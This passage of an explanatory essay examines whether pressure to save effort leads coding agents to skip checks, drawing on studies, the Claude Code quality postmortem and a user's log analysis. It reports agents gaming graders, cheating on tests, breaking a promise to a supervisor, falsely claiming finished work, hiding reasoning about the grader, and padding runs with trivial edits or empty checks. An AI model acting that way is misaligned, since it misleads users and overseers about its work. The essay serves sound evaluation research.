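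To treat checks separately, a training method must first recognise them. *ANTE* (2026), a method for coding agents, distinguishes steps that run a check from all other steps and trains the agent to predict how the check will turn out. It doesn't exempt checks from a price, but a developer could use the same distinction to do so. Exempting every check would be easy to exploit, since an agent could run a meaningless test or present an ordinary search as a check. Good predictions would also help the agent decide when to test, because it learns little from a test that it can reliably predict will pass.

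*VeriCUA* (2026) trains a judge that decides whether another agent has completed a task on a computer. The judge can probe the computer before it gives a verdict. Its reward depends on whether the verdict was correct and whether it probed at all, but not on how many steps the probe took. The judge could not learn when a probe was worthwhile from a reward for correctness alone, because a correct verdict would earn the same reward with or without one.

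*RLVP* (2026) recommends penalising specific bad actions that a program can verify, and giving credit for meeting the corresponding requirement. For example, a developer could penalise a coding agent that declares a repair finished without running the tests after its last edit. That would set a minimum amount of checking without exempting every further test from the per-step penalty. The method has yet to be tried on a highly capable model, and such a rule doesn't measure the quality of the tests.

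### Learning what the grader counts

Rewards can also teach a model to seek higher scores from the grader. An agent may learn that a certain kind of test rarely finds errors, or that graders give lower scores for extra calls. Both lessons produce the same behaviour during training, but the second could lead an agent to skip a test that its user wants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed a way to tell such models apart. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty, and the second copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the first copy then favours completion over honesty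 more than the second does, the model is following the grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

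The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's training differs from o3's in many ways, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seeking.

Other researchers are trying to predict which traits training will spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, according to which selection makes a trait more common if it goes together with reproductive success. Reward takes the place of reproductive success here. In an experiment with school mathematics problems, a feature's initial correlation with reward matched the direction in which training changed it. If a share $q$ of attempts include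 a test, the relevant covariance is

$$\text{Cov}=q(1-q)\,(\bar r_{\text{test}}-\bar r_{\text{no test}}).$$

Training should make agents test less whenever attempts that include testing earn less reward on average, even if nobody meant to discourage it. Testing could also decline because agents tend to test during long runs that earn less reward for other reasons.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards can help on many different tasks. The argument explicitly excludes length penalties. Such a penalty could discourage reward-seeking, because reasoning about the grader takes tokens. It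 could also train the AI model to reason about the grader without writing that reasoning down, which would make reward-seeking harder to detect.

None of these studies trained a model with a penalty for each call and then tested for reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues' method would suit that experiment. One copy of an agent would learn that graders penalise extra calls while users want thorough tests, and the other would learn the reverse. If the first copy tested its work much less than the second, the agent would be saving calls to get a better grade.

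## Evidence that pressure to save effort reduces checking

A price on each call during training is only one way to make an agent save effort. A company can also lower a default setting, cap the tokens in a run or tell the agent to be brief. The worry in each case is that the agent will save effort mainly by checking its work less. The argument runs as follows:

1. Checks cost steps, tokens and time.
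2. The score often doesn't reflect their benefit.
3. Pressure to save effort acts on costs that someone measures.
4. So under pressure, checks go first.

The argument that agents cut checks first predicts that the share $V/E$ falls as $E$ falls, where $V$ is the effort an agent spends on checks and $E$ is its total effort. An agent that does a fifth less of everything also checks a fifth less, but its $V/E$ stays the same. Even if the share falls, the cut does harm only if the missing checks would have found errors.

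### What checks cost and what they save

Checks take up a good part of an agent's work. In *LoLBench* (2026), which sets coding agents long tasks in large software systems, checking used an average of 26.4 per cent of uncached input tokens, compared with 19.8 per cent for editing. The share for checking rose to 36.6 per cent while agents were repairing a solution. A developer who wants a cheaper agent could therefore save many tokens by cutting checks.

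But a check that catches a mistake early can save more effort than it takes. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* reports that small models trained only to judge their own solutions wrote much shorter reasoning than models trained only to produce solutions, with about the same accuracy. The models answered self-contained questions, so this is weak evidence about running tests on software, but it does show that a model can become better at checking while using less reasoning.

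### Benefits that a score leaves out

Tests that an agent passes may not cover the part of the job that went wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work to a shared repository and reported that it was done. It had pushed to the wrong place, so the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed. Checking the pull request would have revealed the mistake, but would not have improved a score based on the 225 tests.

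In that collection, 69.3 per cent of the unfaithful claims overstated what the work had achieved. In 56 claims, the agent inferred that the whole thing worked after completing one part or running a limited check.

A score can also miss a small loss. If success fell from 80 to 77 per cent, a comparison of 500 runs with 500 others would miss the fall about four times out of five. Token savings are much easier to detect because every run adds to the evidence.

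### The Claude Code postmortem

Anthropic ran into this problem with its coding agent, Claude Code, in the spring of 2026. After weeks of complaints from users, it published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the complaints to three changes, each intended to save time or text.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter delays on most tasks. Users could switch back to high, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 and said it had been the wrong trade-off.

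On March 26, Anthropic began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so that users could resume them faster. A bug then made the deletion repeat at every turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also disrupted the cache, which Anthropic believes used up customers' allowances faster. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

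On April 16, Anthropic instructed the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 in a final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal evaluation had shown no loss. Anthropic later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20.

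The word limit is good evidence that an efficiency measure can do damage that ordinary evaluations miss. It is less clear whether Anthropic mainly wanted to reduce delay or token use. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had lowered the effort setting to save tokens, while Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reports that Anthropic denied a shortage of computing power was the reason. The postmortem gives delay as the main reason, but adds that medium effort helped users get more out of their usage limits. Both delay and token use are easier to measure than a small loss of quality.

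The postmortem doesn't show that checks were the first thing the agent cut, because Anthropic measured the quality of the results and did not count skipped checks. An agent that has lost its earlier reasoning could do worse work while running just as many tests. One user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* believed the demand for brevity had suppressed the text in which the agent would have noticed a mismatch with its source. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

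### Fewer files read before each edit

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, had already complained about Claude Code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, she wrote that her team had examined months of logs, and attached a report that Claude itself had generated. InfoQ credits her with an analysis of 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls. The same totals appear in benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, which seems to be the same analysis and gives these figures:

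| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | Edits as a share of tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 7.1% |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 13.2% |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 15.4% |

Reading a file before editing it helps prevent errors, whereas a check looks for errors in finished work, so the table doesn't show whether the agents tested less. But it is an example of how the share of value-adding steps can mislead, since edits more than doubled as a share of tool calls while the user grew increasingly dissatisfied.

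The report attributes the decline to shorter reasoning. Claude Code gradually stopped storing the model's reasoning in its logs from early March, so the report estimated the length of the reasoning from a signature attached to each passage. By this estimate, the median length had fallen from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February.

Boris Cherny (bcherny), who leads Claude Code, replied that Anthropic had hidden the reasoning but not shortened it, and that its absence from the logs had probably influenced Claude's analysis. This is a fair objection to the report's claim that hiding the reasoning coincided with the loss of quality. The objection doesn't affect the counts of reads and edits, which anyone can make without seeing the reasoning.

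Cherny pointed to two other changes. From February 9, the newly released Opus 4.6 set its own reasoning length at each turn, and in early March the default effort fell to medium. Only the February change fits the timing. Files read per edit dropped from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the following week, about two weeks before the default changed. The caching bug and the word limit came even later. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a blog post, adds that Laurenzo's team had already been using maximum effort, which had not helped, and that an independent daily benchmark of Claude Code still showed normal results at the time.

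The baseline also has problems. The percentages imply only about 1,160 edits in the first period, compared with about 15,000 in the last, and most of the January logs had been lost. The user ran up to three sessions at once in February and often ten or more in March, on a wider range of projects, and some kinds of work require less reading than others. At least one of the report's counts must also be incomplete, because the figures for the first period alone imply over 16,000 tool calls, but the report lists fewer than 1,600 requests to the model for January and February combined.

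The report also includes a count from a script that stopped the agent from giving up early, which fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. This is weaker evidence of a change than it appears, because the user wrote the script in response to that behaviour, so it may not have been running earlier.

The logs are reasonable evidence that these agents read less before editing, but they don't show why. A different user's sessions offer some evidence that short reasoning is the cause. After reading five transcripts, Cherny reported that the model did no reasoning at all in the turns where it made things up, such as a version number, while turns with long reasoning were correct. That user had set the effort to high, so the default setting didn't cause those errors either.

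### Corner-cutting in a bank

People's work can lose quality in a similar way under time pressure. In *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, Oliva and Sterman (2001) modelled a consumer-lending centre at a large British bank, using records, interviews and observations. When more work arrived than the staff could handle, employees spent less time on each order. Managers could easily see the faster work but not the poorer service, so the shorter time gradually became the standard. A temporary staff shortage could therefore lower service quality permanently.

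An agent doesn't adjust its own standards from one run to the next, but its developers may. Some training methods adjust the standard automatically by judging each attempt against the shortest correct one so far. Anthropic's case ended differently because users complained enough that the company restored the old default after about five weeks. Users can only complain about losses they notice, and an error that checks miss may not be found for months.

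### Experiments that change the effort setting

Most of the direct evidence comes from running the same model at several effort settings. Sun and colleagues labelled the steps in which agents planned a check, ran one or confirmed a result, and found that agents often took more of these steps at higher effort. Zeng and colleagues, who come closest to measuring $V/E$, found that as effort rises, an agent can spend a smaller share of its reasoning on drawing conclusions from information it already has, and a larger share on retrieving information, interpreting it, checking results and recovering from problems. Lower effort may therefore reduce the share spent on checking, but it would also reduce the shares spent on the other three, so the finding doesn't show that agents cut checking first. It also concerns what the agents reasoned about rather than how many tests they ran.

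More checking didn't always help. In one of Sun and colleagues' tasks, GLM-5.2 had to remove secret data from a software project. At maximum effort, it checked more but also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record it was supposed to keep. It failed the task, which it had passed at a lower effort setting.

Less effort was also harmless in some cases. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Claude Opus 5 got full marks on two easy tasks at every effort setting. One of them took 9 turns and cost $1.00 at low effort, compared with 20 turns and $2.71 at high effort. Scores had more room to improve in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), which asked agents to fix faults that did not exist. The right response was to change nothing. GPT-5.4 mini did this in 61.5 per cent of cases at the lowest effort and 65.8 per cent at the highest, a difference well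 within the margin of error. The agents did better when the request made clear that leaving the code alone was acceptable.

Training a model to be brief can directly remove checks. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) gives an example in which the original model checked its answer seven more times after first reaching the right one. One trained version checked three times, and another did not check at all. The skipped checks were unnecessary in hindsight, but a trained model would also have skipped them if its first answer had been wrong.

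Accuracy depends more on which checks are removed than on how many. Long and colleagues suppressed only the kinds of recheck that had rarely found errors, which shortened reasoning by about 9 per cent and slightly raised the accuracy of two models. Cutting off everything after the first candidate answer shortened one model's reasoning by up to 30 per cent but lowered its accuracy by 3.8 percentage points.

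### Experiments with hard limits

A hard limit can remove checks even if the agent doesn't respond to it. An agent can only test an edit after making it, so stopping a run early tends to remove the test. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) gave three coding agents either 60 or 600 seconds to write software tests. With 60 seconds, an average of 10.5 per cent of the tests in Java and 5.5 per cent of those in Python ran successfully. With 600 seconds, over 90 per cent did in both languages. The short limit had often cut the agents off before they could try out their tests and repair them. It didn't always save many tokens, since some agents used only moderately more with the longer limit.

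*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents also economise when they know about a limit. It used 136 small program repairs, with four runs of each under every condition. The limit was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Some agents received a sentence stating the budget, and others received an irrelevant sentence of similar length as a placebo.

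| Condition | Solved | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, no added sentence | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| No limit, budget stated | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Limit, no added sentence | 53.5% | 630 |
| Limit, irrelevant sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Limit, budget stated | 57.9% | 609 |

The budget limit itself lowered success by 20 percentage points. Neither telling the agent about the limit nor showing it a running countdown made a significant difference compared with the placebo. Without the placebo, stating the limit would have appeared to raise success by 4.4 points.

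The saving is less impressive than the averages suggest, because most of it came from stopping failures sooner. A quarter of the runs without the limit failed only after reaching a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and those runs account for nearly all of the 10,088-token average.

This experiment can't show whether agents skip tests under pressure, because the harness tested every attempt automatically. The one exception was an attempt that went over the limit, which the harness discarded untested. The main model was also a small open model, and more capable agents may respond differently to a stated budget.

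Other kinds of pressure have given mixed results. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models coding tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. Some agents were also told that they had failed repeatedly or faced shutdown. This pressure had no significant effect on cheating after correction for multiple comparisons. The choice of model mattered far more. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 per cent of attempts, while two Claude models never did. With one added sentence giving the instructions priority over the tests, agents did not cheat in any of 280 further attempts.

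Ozer and Nti included time pressure only in a separate part of the study, where models chose between hypothetical options. GPT-5.6 never chose a shortcut there, so such answers are a poor guide to what an agent will do.

### Skipped work without any pressure

Agents often skip work even when nobody asks them to save effort. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review collections of files small enough to fit in the model's context window. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line of it. In 80.4 per cent of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its final report or didn't mention the unread files.

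Developers now cover this behaviour in their system cards, the documents that describe how a new model was tested. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success". OpenAI had attributed similar claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by rewarding models for admitting failure, but the GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews.

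*Polished but Unresolved* (2026) identifies a pattern of activity inside the model, called late-stage pressure, that is associated with finishing too early and submitting answers that look complete but don't meet all the requirements. Changing this activity changed the agents' behaviour, but the experiments don't establish that it is the main cause of these failures.

Agents skip so much work even without a budget that an evaluator can't attribute every missing check to one. A direct test would run the same agent on the same tasks at different prices per step, let the agent decide whether to test, and count both the tests it ran after its last edit and the errors it missed. None of these experiments did all of this. The evidence that hard limits cut off checks is fairly strong. There is some evidence that lower effort can reduce the share of work spent on checking, and very little that agents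 respond to a stated budget by dropping checks first.

### Planting known faults

If a score leaves out errors that escaped checking, an evaluator can reveal some of them by planting defects in advance. Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each collection of files. They confirmed that a model could find each defect when given only the relevant files, and that it didn't report the defect after they removed it.

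Agents that had read at least part of every file missed 32.4 per cent of the planted defects, while those that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 per cent. A customer reading the final reports couldn't have told the two groups apart. Agents reported a defect 83.2 per cent of the time when they had seen all the evidence for it, and 1.8 per cent of the time when they had not. Most of the reading that agents skipped in these reviews would therefore not have been wasted effort.

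Planted faults also give an estimate of how many real ones remain. If an agent finds $s$ of $S$ planted faults and $n$ real ones, and both kinds are equally hard to find, then the expected number of real faults still in the code is

$$n\cdot\frac{S-s}{s}.$$

An agent that finds 8 of 10 planted faults and 4 real ones has probably left one real fault behind.

Real faults are often harder to find than planted ones, which makes the estimate too low. In the invoice system, an evaluator might plant misplaced decimal points, while the real fault comes from a mistaken belief about when the shop rounds its prices. The method also needs about 250 faults to measure a detection rate of about 80 per cent to within 5 percentage points. If developers train agents on the results, the agents may learn to look for the kinds of fault that evaluators tend to plant.

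### Exempting checks from the price

Another remedy is not to count a check against the agent when it follows a change. The harness can use the same rule as for repeated look-ups, and count a test only if nothing it depends on has changed since it last ran. In the invoice run, neither test after an edit would count against the agent, but running the same tests a third time without another edit would.

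An agent could get around this rule by making a trivial edit before each test. The rule also penalizes running a different check on unchanged code, which may be the most valuable kind of check. For example, before emailing 400 corrected invoices, the agent might recalculate a few of them by another method. The exemption also doesn't help under a hard limit, because the run can end before the test. A harness could reserve enough tokens for one last test, so that the agent can't use them on another edit.

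A separate budget for checking gives more freedom. An agent might have twelve steps for the work and four for checks, with no transfers between them. Skipping a test would then free no steps for editing. The right number of steps for checks varies by task, because it depends on the risk of an error and the damage it would do.

The agent can also fill the allowance with empty checks, and even a thousand real tests can provide little assurance, as with the rebuilt *less* program. Developers could instead reward the agent for the share of planted faults that its checks find. Empty checks would then add nothing to the reward, but how well the reward worked would depend on how well the evaluator guessed which faults the agent is likely to make.
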